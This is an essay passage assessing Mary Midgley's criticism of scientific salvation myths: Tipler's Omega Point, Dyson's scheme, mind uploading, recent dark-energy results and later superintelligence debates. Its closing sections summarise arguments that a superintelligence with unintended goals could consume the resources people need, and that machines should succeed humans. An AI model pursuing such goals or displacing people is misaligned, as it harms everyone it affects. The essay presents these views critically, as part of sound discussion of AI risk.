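Tipler later confirmed Midgley's suspicion about motives in his own case. The critical notice *Tipler* quotes the opening of his book *The Physics of Immortality*, where he promises that physics will resurrect everyone who has ever lived and tells readers who fear death or have lost someone they love to "Be comforted". Resurrection also gives the stored information a use, which answers Midgley's other objection. Later in the book, Tipler says that he does not yet believe in the Omega Point, because the only evidence for it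 is theoretical beauty, though he gives it a very good chance of being right.

Identifying the motive behind a theory does not refute it. Fear of death also leads people to fund cancer research, and some of that research works. Midgley's diagnosis can, however, help explain why someone would write 500 pages about a theory he thought had no experimental support.

### Whether a person is a program

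The three forecasts rely on the idea that a mind can survive a change of material. Tipler states this most bluntly in *The Physics of Immortality*, where he calls a human soul "nothing but a program being run on a computer", the computer being the brain. Midgley called the belief that people are really the same as computer programs a groundless superstition. She said readers fail to recognise it as one because they don't expect superstition from scientists.

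Midgley explained the appeal of machine transcendence through the history of machine imagery. Each age tends to model the world on the technology that most impresses it. People pictured the world as clockwork, then as colliding atoms, then as information in a computer, and more recently as genes that engineers can edit. In *Science and Poetry* (2001), she traced atomism back to the Roman poet Lucretius, who offered it partly as a cure for the fear of death and the gods. Atomism therefore came with a moral vision from the start, and she thought later scientists had inherited both.

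On this account, Barrow and Tipler called people programs because they were writing in the computer age. That is a reason to be suspicious of the image, but an image drawn from technology can still be accurate, as when we call the heart a pump. Computers are also a more plausible model of everything than clocks were, because a general-purpose computer can imitate any process that follows computable rules.

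*Ain't Nobody Here But Us Machines* grants that people are molecular machines, but says that it takes "another leap of faith" to conclude that ordinary computing hardware could realise them, because some behaviour may depend on the particular molecules in human bodies. The critical notice of Tipler argues that a perfect computer model of a person represents someone as having flesh, blood and consciousness, but contains none of them. A simulated storm makes nothing wet, but a simulated calculation is a real calculation, so the dispute is about whether simulating consciousness would produce it or only represent it.

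Midgley also accused these writers of bringing back the separable soul that they claimed to have outgrown. Descartes had divided people into a mechanical body and an immortal soul. Later scientists kept the mechanical body and dropped the soul. Advocates of uploading then described the mind as a program that could leave the body at death, as the soul was supposed to. Moravec practically accepted the charge by titling an essay *Dualism Through Reductionism*. In its central story, a robot surgeon works through a conscious patient's brain, transferring its functions to a computer bit by bit until the person is running on the machine.

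Functionalists can reply that no soul is involved. They hold that a mind is an organisation, defined by what its parts do, and that other materials could carry it. Such a mind always needs something physical to run on, just as a tune needs an instrument or a recording, whereas Descartes's soul could exist without any matter. Tipler likewise assumes, in *The Omega Point as Eschaton*, that thinking is a purely physical process of the brain and that personality dies with the brain.

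Midgley's alternative was the continuity of soul and body that she admired in Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas. But functionalists also cite Aristotle, who described the soul as the form of a living body, in support of their view. The functionalist Hilary Putnam wrote that Aristotle had seen that the important thing is form, not matter. Midgley and the functionalists can agree that the soul is not a separate thing inside the body and still disagree about how much of the body belongs to the form.

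Midgley's criticism is strongest against Bernal's treatment of the body. A functionalist who wanted to preserve a whole person would have to ask what hormones, gut, skin and muscles contribute to that person's organisation. Bernal discards most of these and assumes that what remains is what matters. He does so because he ranks intellect above feeling, which functionalism does not require. In a passage that Gustafson quotes, Midgley objects to treating the body as "a rather unsatisfactory ship in which the intellect has to sail".

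Uploading is also harder to trust because programs, unlike souls, can be copied. According to the critical notice, engineers could build many robots from one life, perhaps one for each minute of it. These robots could not all be the original person. A defender can say that survival requires only a suitable connection with the earlier person, and that two successors are as good as one. Some philosophers accept that, but this kind of survival is less than most people understand by an offer of eternal life.

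### What happened to the physics

Midgley wrote her main criticisms before 1998, when two teams of astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The usual explanation is dark energy, whose nature is unknown. The simplest candidate is a cosmological constant, which gives empty space a fixed energy density.

In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Krauss and Starkman (2000) worked out what this means for Dyson's scheme. If dark energy is constant, nothing outside the local supercluster will be detectable in a little over two trillion years, and space will never cool below a minimum temperature slightly above absolute zero. Dyson's scheme requires the energy used per thought to keep falling without limit as life cools, so it fails if there is a permanent minimum temperature. *The Beginning and the End* reports that Dyson accepted that the scheme fails if the acceleration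 continues.

Krauss and Starkman went further and argued that life could not last for ever in any expanding universe. Dyson could accept their calculation that a civilisation can collect only finite energy, since he claimed to need no more. Their argument about hibernation is more troublesome. A sleeper needs an alarm clock, which uses power and will eventually fail. A finite system must also erase old memories to make room for new ones, which produces heat. Dyson replied that analogue computers could escape the argument against digital ones. But he had stopped claiming that the scheme works in the universe astronomers were then describing.

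The Omega Point fit the evidence less well, because it needs the universe to collapse and observations pointed to endless expansion. Since 2024 that conclusion has become less settled. Cosmologists describe dark energy by the ratio of its pressure to its density, which is exactly −1 for a cosmological constant. They measure exploding stars and the spacing of galaxies to test whether the ratio has changed.

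*ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026) recounts how a sample of about 1,500 supernovae gave a weak hint in 2024 that dark energy changes, and how the galaxy survey DESI later strengthened it with data from 14 million galaxies. According to *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026), DESI's galaxies and the radiation left over from the Big Bang together favour changing dark energy at 3.1 sigma. Adding supernovae gives between 2.8 and 4.2 sigma, depending on the catalogue. Physicists usually require five sigma to claim a discovery, and the dependence on the catalogue is a reason for caution. Turyshev (2026), in *Dark Energy After DESI DR2*, calculates how small errors in supernova brightness could bias the result.

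More evidence arrived in the second half of 2026. A larger catalogue of supernovas also suggests that dark energy is changing (Lea, 2026, *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*). The final results of a 20-year galaxy survey don't quite fit the leading theory either (Quanta Magazine, 2026, *What Makes Up the Cosmos?*). The expansion of the universe is still accelerating (Lea, 2026, *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*), but *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) describes a remote possibility that it will eventually reverse and end in a "Big Crunch".

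If dark energy fades to nothing, the universe could go on expanding without a fixed minimum temperature. That would help Dyson's scheme, though life would still need a reliable alarm clock to wake it from hibernation. Tipler's scheme requires the universe to collapse completely, and life to have spread everywhere and to control how the collapse proceeds. The measurements concern the past, and a formula that fits the past does not determine what dark energy will do over the next trillion years.

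Midgley mainly doubted that endless existence was a sensible thing to organise one's hopes around, and a favourable measurement of dark energy would not change that. But observations are relevant to her claim that these forecasts are myths presented as science, because they have counted against two of the forecasts. Tipler was right to call his theory falsifiable.

### Memes, dolphins and machines

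Midgley's own view of persons starts with whole living creatures. She thought the disembodied soul was a bad idea, and that it was just as bad to give the soul's role to the brain or the genes, as if they controlled a passive person. To understand why Napoleon invaded Russia, she says, people first try to follow his reasoning, and only if that reasoning seems crazy do they look for a brain tumour. Historians, economists and doctors can all explain the same decision, and none of their explanations makes the others unreal.

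She rejected memes for the same reason. Dawkins had proposed that tunes, fashions and beliefs are units of culture that copy themselves from brain to brain, much as genes spread through a population. Midgley replied that culture does not come in units. A custom is a way people behave, and it makes sense only alongside their other habits and purposes. Explaining the spread of witch-hunting by saying its memes were good at spreading leaves out what the hunters feared and wanted.

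The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further and argued that memes help to build the self, which he compared to a centre of gravity, a useful abstraction that no one will find inside the brain. Midgley asked who the memes were supposed to infect if they had made the host. She also thought the theory undermined itself, since if it were true, it would be one more successful meme. Dennett can answer that some ideas spread because they are true, and that physicists do not call centres of gravity unreal. Her objection works against treating memes as agents, but it is weaker against his account of the self.

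In *Are You an Illusion?* (2014), Midgley disputed Francis Crick's claim that a person's joys, sorrows and sense of identity are no more than the behaviour of nerve cells. She argued that an illusion needs someone to be deceived, and that a scientist who dismisses conscious thought has used it to reach that conclusion. This refutes the claim that there are no thinkers. But many who call the self an illusion mean only that there is no inner controller separate from the rest of the person, and Midgley agreed.

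Her essay "Is a Dolphin a Person?" discusses a trial in Hawaii that followed the release of two dolphins from a university laboratory in 1977. The court refused to count a dolphin as a person. Midgley pointed out that the law already treats companies as persons, and that societies have often denied personhood to women and slaves, so being a person has never simply meant being human. In her view, creatures earn consideration as fellow beings through feeling and social ties more than through intellectual power, and those that form deep and lasting relationships have the strongest claims.

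In *Animals and Why They Matter* (1983), she had argued that human societies have always been mixed communities, with animals as members. People could tame dogs, horses and elephants because these animals responded to social signals and became attached to particular humans. Taming also required people to treat the animals as creatures with moods and wishes.

By inference, cleverness alone would give a machine no claim on anyone under this standard. A system that could prove any theorem would have no claim if it felt nothing, while a much simpler one might have a claim if things could go well or badly for it. It would need attachments of its own, as well as people attached to it. It would be hard to establish that a machine had such attachments. A dolphin's distress resembles that of other mammals, which share its ancestry and much of its nervous system, but a machine that has learned from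 human writing could describe loneliness fluently whether or not it was lonely.

However, Midgley's criterion does not seem to require flesh. If an uploaded copy of someone had feelings and cared about that person's family, it would apparently count as a fellow being. She could accept that and still deny that the original person had survived.

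## What her critique shows about later debates on superintelligence

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often compare forecasts of superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field, to religious prophecy. Many conclude that this resemblance alone is reason to distrust the forecasts. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot places warnings about AI in a long line of stories about transformation and redemption. Thelot thinks the similarity makes the warnings less important for policy and more interesting as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties".

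The usual objection to her critique is that the origin or appeal of a belief does not settle whether it is true. In *The World Set Free* (1914), H. G. Wells imagined a war fought with atomic bombs, after which the survivors build a peaceful world state. The story follows the apocalyptic pattern of destruction followed by paradise. Atomic bombs were used in war 31 years later, but no world state followed. Anyone who dismissed the whole story because of its pattern would have been wrong about the bombs.

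In *AI vs IQ*, a review of a book of essays on the singularity, Cave writes that the "quasi-religious awe" around the idea had made him a sceptic, but that he gave up dismissing it on those grounds. He came to think that people can project old fantasies onto something that still happens, as they did with flying.

The resemblance does weaken popular belief as evidence for a forecast. Suppose people would believe in a coming paradise just as readily whether or not it was coming. If $T$ means that the forecast is true and $B$ that many people believe it, then $P(B \mid T) = P(B \mid \neg T)$, and by Bayes's theorem learning $B$ leaves the probability of $T$ unchanged. The forecast's popularity is then no evidence for or against it, so someone still has to examine the other reasons.

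Thelot also writes that the predicted apocalypse is "no different than the ones of yesteryears". This suggests a better argument, that earlier prophecies failed and so this one probably will too. Those failures are strong evidence against a new prophecy based on scripture or revelation, but weaker evidence against a forecast with different grounds. The record also could not include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to compile it.

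Midgley's own position is narrower than Thelot's. In *Science As Salvation*, Midgley (1992) calls the idea of reaching salvation through science "by no means nonsense", but says that its many strands need sorting. The idea was natural in the seventeenth century, because scientists saw nature as God's creation and studied it to celebrate his glory. Writers who drop God but still expect salvation need another reason to expect it, and Midgley usually finds none in the books she discusses. She uses the religious pattern to see where a reason is needed, but only the lack of one counts against the forecast.

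Critics therefore have to repeat the search for every new forecast. A reviewer of Midgley's *The Myths We Live By* complained that most of its chapters run to only five or six pages, too short for the careful argument that such large subjects need. Her essays on Day or Stock cannot replace an examination of a forecast that rests on different arguments.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, lays out the case in premises so that opponents can see what they have to deny. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are roughly these:

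1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Soon after AI, there will be AI+.
3. Soon after AI+, there will be AI++.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to go ahead.

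Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to do it faster. Midgley's objection to treating a person as a program does little to weaken the first argument, because Chalmers measures intelligence here purely by behaviour. A machine that felt and understood nothing would still count as intelligent, and could still transform the world. Her objection matters more to his later questions about whether an uploaded person would be conscious and would be the same person.

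The second premise depends on people creating AI by a method they can easily improve. Programs and learning algorithms usually meet this condition, but human reproduction does not because, as Chalmers remarks, better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. He also says that computer technology "always advances", which is a small example of the escalator myth. Midgley could fairly object if the premise depended on that remark, but the argument about improvable methods works without it.

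The third premise needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more capable than the last, 49 generations produce more than a hundredfold improvement, since $1.1^{49} \approx 107$. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to a singularity, and an opponent can raise this objection without mentioning religion.

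Midgley's distinction between cleverness and good sense does bear on the argument for an intelligence explosion. Even in the version that doesn't treat intelligence as a single quantity, a self-amplifying skill such as programming leads to an explosion in other capacities only if they rise with it. Whether they do is a separate question for each capacity. Chalmers finds it more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy, and he allows that intelligence may correlate poorly with wisdom. An explosion in scientific ability might therefore not increase wisdom. He argues that a system with great design ability could create happy systems without being happy itself, but adds that its designers would have to choose to do so, which makes the outcome depend on what the designers want.

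Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people may not want superintelligence or may act to prevent it. Midgley's work bears most directly on this part of his argument. If she persuaded enough people that evolution has no summit to reach, they might stop funding the research. That would prevent a singularity without refuting Chalmers, whose conclusion only concerns what happens if nobody makes such a decision. However, persuading one country might not be enough. When Chalmers discussed the subject at West Point, the consensus there was that the American government would not block the research, because a foreign power would then be more likely to succeed first.

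Chalmers does not fit Midgley's picture of blind faith. He admits that every route to AI had proved surprisingly difficult and that the field had a long history of failed optimism. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one-half, and said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. He declines to say whether a singularity would be good, but argues that even a small chance of one is reason enough to think about how to influence how it turns out.

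### Critics who compare the forecasts with religion

Several later critics have made the religious comparison in more detail than Midgley did for Moravec or Kurzweil. In *A Better Life Through Information Technology?*, DeLashmutt (2006) accuses Moravec, Kurzweil and Tipler of being certain about what information technology will achieve, believing uncritically in progress, and hoping that technology can answer people's deepest religious concerns. The article does not cite Midgley, but its criticism of their belief in progress is close to her criticism of the escalator myth. DeLashmutt quotes Kurzweil as saying that the purpose of life "is to evolve", which is almost an explicit statement of that myth.

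DeLashmutt's alternative to postponing death is the Christian hope of passing through it into eternal life, and he says that avoiding death amounts to avoiding salvation. Midgley, who was not religious, could not have used this argument, and it gives non-Christians no reason to change their minds. He also calls the pursuit of radical life extension self-centred. But doctors postpone death every day, and people want longer lives for their children and friends as well as for themselves.

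Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, gave the fullest account of the resemblance in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), which compares popular books on robotics with early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) lists four shared features. Moravec and Kurzweil divide the world into mind and body, with machines on the side of mind. They feel alienated because biological minds learn slowly and die. They expect a glorious new world of computation to end this alienation, and humans to enter that world by uploading their minds. The timetable is also similar. In the Book of Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the New Jerusalem appears, and in the robotics books technology creates an earthly paradise before biological life gives way to something else.

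Geraci (2010) does not conclude from this resemblance that the promises are false. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, he argues that they shape public discussion "whether or not they are plausible", and he traces their influence. Kurzweil spoke to the United States Congress in favour of a nanotechnology programme, and Geraci credits advocacy by Kurzweil and others with a doubling of federal spending on such research, though Congress had other reasons to fund it. In Geraci's survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 per cent had read at least one of the books he calls apocalyptic, but the survey reached people partly through a robotics website, so it is weak evidence about the wider public. More than 1,200 people applied for 40 places on the first graduate programme at Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found on a NASA site with money from Google. Together, the evidence shows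 that these ideas reached people with money and power.

Geraci's comparison with Japan helps to separate religion's influence on beliefs about machines from the truth of those beliefs. When Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals to welcome them. Geraci thinks that the Shinto and Buddhist idea that objects can be sacred helped the Japanese accept robots without expecting an apocalypse. If he is right, religious background affects what people hope or fear from a robot but not how well it works, so his history cannot settle what machines will be able to do. Neither his 2010 article nor the 2019 introduction cites Midgley, although his interest in how a picture of the world directs attention is very like hers.

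AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres point to a different origin. Their 2024 paper, introduced on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute DAIR, argues that the values behind much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match humans across most tasks, have roots in Anglo-American eugenics. According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was curating a series on modern eugenics. It stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) and longtermism (the view that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority).

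A history like this matters if people still use the old assumptions. Someone who ranks human lives by measured intelligence can be criticised for doing so now, and the history helps critics recognise the assumption. But a person can support AI research without ranking lives this way, and the history is then no objection to their reasons.

*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a reply to Gebru and Torres posted on a forum for effective altruists, applies their argument from origins to their own criticism. It argues that their attack on millenarianism, the expectation of a coming perfect age, echoes theological debates of the early and middle twentieth century. If religious ancestry discredited an idea, it would discredit their criticism too, so neither side can sensibly use ancestry as a test of truth.

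In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan instead questions whether the label is informative, since the beliefs it covers are only loosely connected. This is a serious problem because the label covers both people who want to build superintelligence quickly and people who want to stop anyone from building it.

The writer Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, comes closest to Midgley's way of arguing. In an interview, *More Everything Forever, MORE MORE MORE!*, he describes a Silicon Valley ideology that treats technological salvation as the solution to all of humanity's problems. The publisher's summary, Hachette's *More Everything Forever* (2025), calls the visions in his book both wildly implausible and often profoundly immoral. Like Midgley, Becker makes both charges, which need different evidence. A reader could accept that a city on Mars is impossible and still think it worth wanting,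 or believe that machines could run the world and find the prospect dreadful.

Transhumanists have long had an answer to the charge that their movement is a religion. The *Transhumanist FAQ* (2003), written mainly by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, concedes that transhumanism may serve some of the functions of religion, such as giving people a sense of direction, but says that transhumanists rely on reason and evidence instead of supernatural help. Midgley could accept both points, since she did not object to faith as such, but she would ask to see the evidence.

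In a 2008 report on brain emulation, which Chalmers cites, Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg divided the task into scanning a brain, turning the scans into a model and running the model on a computer. They estimated what each step would require at different levels of detail. Critics can check those estimates, much as the Stephensons' backers could inspect their engines, but the estimates do not show that the emulation would be the person whose brain was scanned.

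### Near, desirable or deadly

People often apply the label "religious" to three separate claims: that superintelligence is near, that it would save humanity or rightly replace it, and that it could kill everyone. People hold these claims in different combinations, and Midgley's arguments apply to some of the claims more than others.

The claim that superintelligence is near is a prediction about technology. The title of Mowshowitz's 2026 article on AI research gives 2027 as a possible start date for AI systems that improve themselves. Midgley can ask for grounds, and the measured growth in what AI systems can do now provides some. She wrote in 2003 that hard experience had cut back many early claims for AI. That was fair then, but it is no longer a reason to doubt forecasts based on current systems. Forecasters still have to show that the trends will continue as far as they predict.

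Her arguments are strongest against the claim that machines should replace people. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable. He gave four reasons: no single government or consensus controls the world, researchers will work out how intelligence operates, they will not stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power. The last is doubtful as a general rule, since the cleverest people seldom run countries. Even if all four are true, they show only that succession will happen, not that it should. Sutton suggested that people could think of the machines as their offspring and be proud of them, but parents can have good reason to be horrified by what their children do.

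*Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, published in The New Atlantis, criticizes the case for replacing humans with machines on different grounds. Moravec and others promise a future beyond human understanding, yet say it will be better. The essay compares this to asking a distant lemur-like ancestor to imagine a good human life, although humans share more with that ancestor than they would with the machines. If the successors' lives are incomprehensible, nobody can recommend them by human standards. Midgley likewise objected to confidence in an unspecified goal, and the essay adds a reason why the goal has to stay unspecified.

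An advocate could reply that designers might give the machines human values, so that people could at least understand what the machines were trying to do. Chalmers discusses this possibility and thinks such machines might pass those values on to their successors. He also says there is a case for calling the replacement of humans objectively good if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. Midgley would reject that condition because she based a creature's claims on feeling and attachment. By that standard, a machine that had both would deserve a place among other creatures but would have no right to replace them.

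The warning that superintelligence could kill everyone includes an apocalypse but lacks two of Geraci's features, a glorious new world and better bodies. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that companies train AI systems without being able to specify what the systems will come to want. They say a superintelligence that wanted almost anything other than what its makers intended would use up resources that people need to live.

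Yudkowsky's early hope for superintelligence rested on a different argument from his later warning. Chalmers quotes a 1996 article in which Yudkowsky assumed that computing speed doubles every two years of work. Once machines did the work, the first doubling would take two years, the next one year and the next six months. The series $2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots$ adds up to four years, by which time speed would have become infinite. Physics rules that out, and Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete. Midgley's objections to extending a trend for ever fit the 1996 article well but not the 2025 book, whose argument requires machines to be more capable than people, not infinitely fast.

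Midgley's view that clever people can be as wicked as stupid ones even supports part of the warning. If she was right, nobody can rely on a machine's intelligence to make it kind. Cave reports that some contributors to the essays on Chalmers follow Kant in thinking that great intellect brings moral goodness, including Tipler, who argues for the "inevitable goodness" of the singularity. Most follow Hume in thinking that intelligence and values are separate, so a superintelligence could be malign.

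Her attack on evolution as a religion was also aimed at a different belief from Yudkowsky and Soares's. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Mary Midgley, “Against Humanism”* (2014), she describes faith in a benign force that will carry people forward "however stupidly we act". Yudkowsky and Soares say nearly the opposite, that stupid actions could be fatal and that people should stop before taking them. But her demand for grounds applies to how confident they are. Training might produce good enough aims, or developers might discover bad ones in time. A reader who thinks either is fairly likely can accept that the risk is serious without accepting the certainty in their book's title.

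### Money and attention

Midgley also worried that grand visions draw resources away from other work. She objected to how fast money flowed into biotechnology, and to a habit of seeking biochemical answers to social problems. She gave the example of liver transplants. Alcohol causes much of the demand for them, but it is easier to call for transplant research than to work out what to do about drinking. The speed and scale of the effort going in one direction alarmed her, though she did not object to single projects that people introduced slowly and critically.

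That worry applies to the race to build superintelligence. DAIR mocks the seven trillion dollars that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reportedly wanted for the project. The Gifford Lectures' summary of her series says society has moved its need for salvation from science to technology. If investors expect AI to cure every disease and end poverty, ordinary clinics and schools can look like a poor use of money. Advocates defend their priorities, Geraci notes, by saying future technology will solve many of today's main ethical and practical problems, but the people who have those problems now may not live to see them solved.

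Critics often extend the complaint to spending on AI risk, where it is weaker. If a dangerous system could arrive within the lifetime of people now alive, protecting them is a present need. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, which would justify considerable expense. But almost any sum can look reasonable if the imagined disaster is large enough, even if its probability is small and arbitrary. People who ask for money to reduce the risk therefore have to give reasons for their probability estimate and show that their precautions would help.

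The case is also weaker when it depends on trillions of future people living among the stars, because Midgley's doubts about distant paradises apply to that reasoning. But the warning does not need those future people, since the deaths of everyone now alive would be bad enough. Her transplant example also supports some precautions. Limits on training, outside inspections and rules about who may run a powerful system are social measures, more like a policy on drinking than a new surgical technique. A laboratory that builds a dangerous machine and trusts a later machine to control it is relying on a technical remedy, like the transplant.
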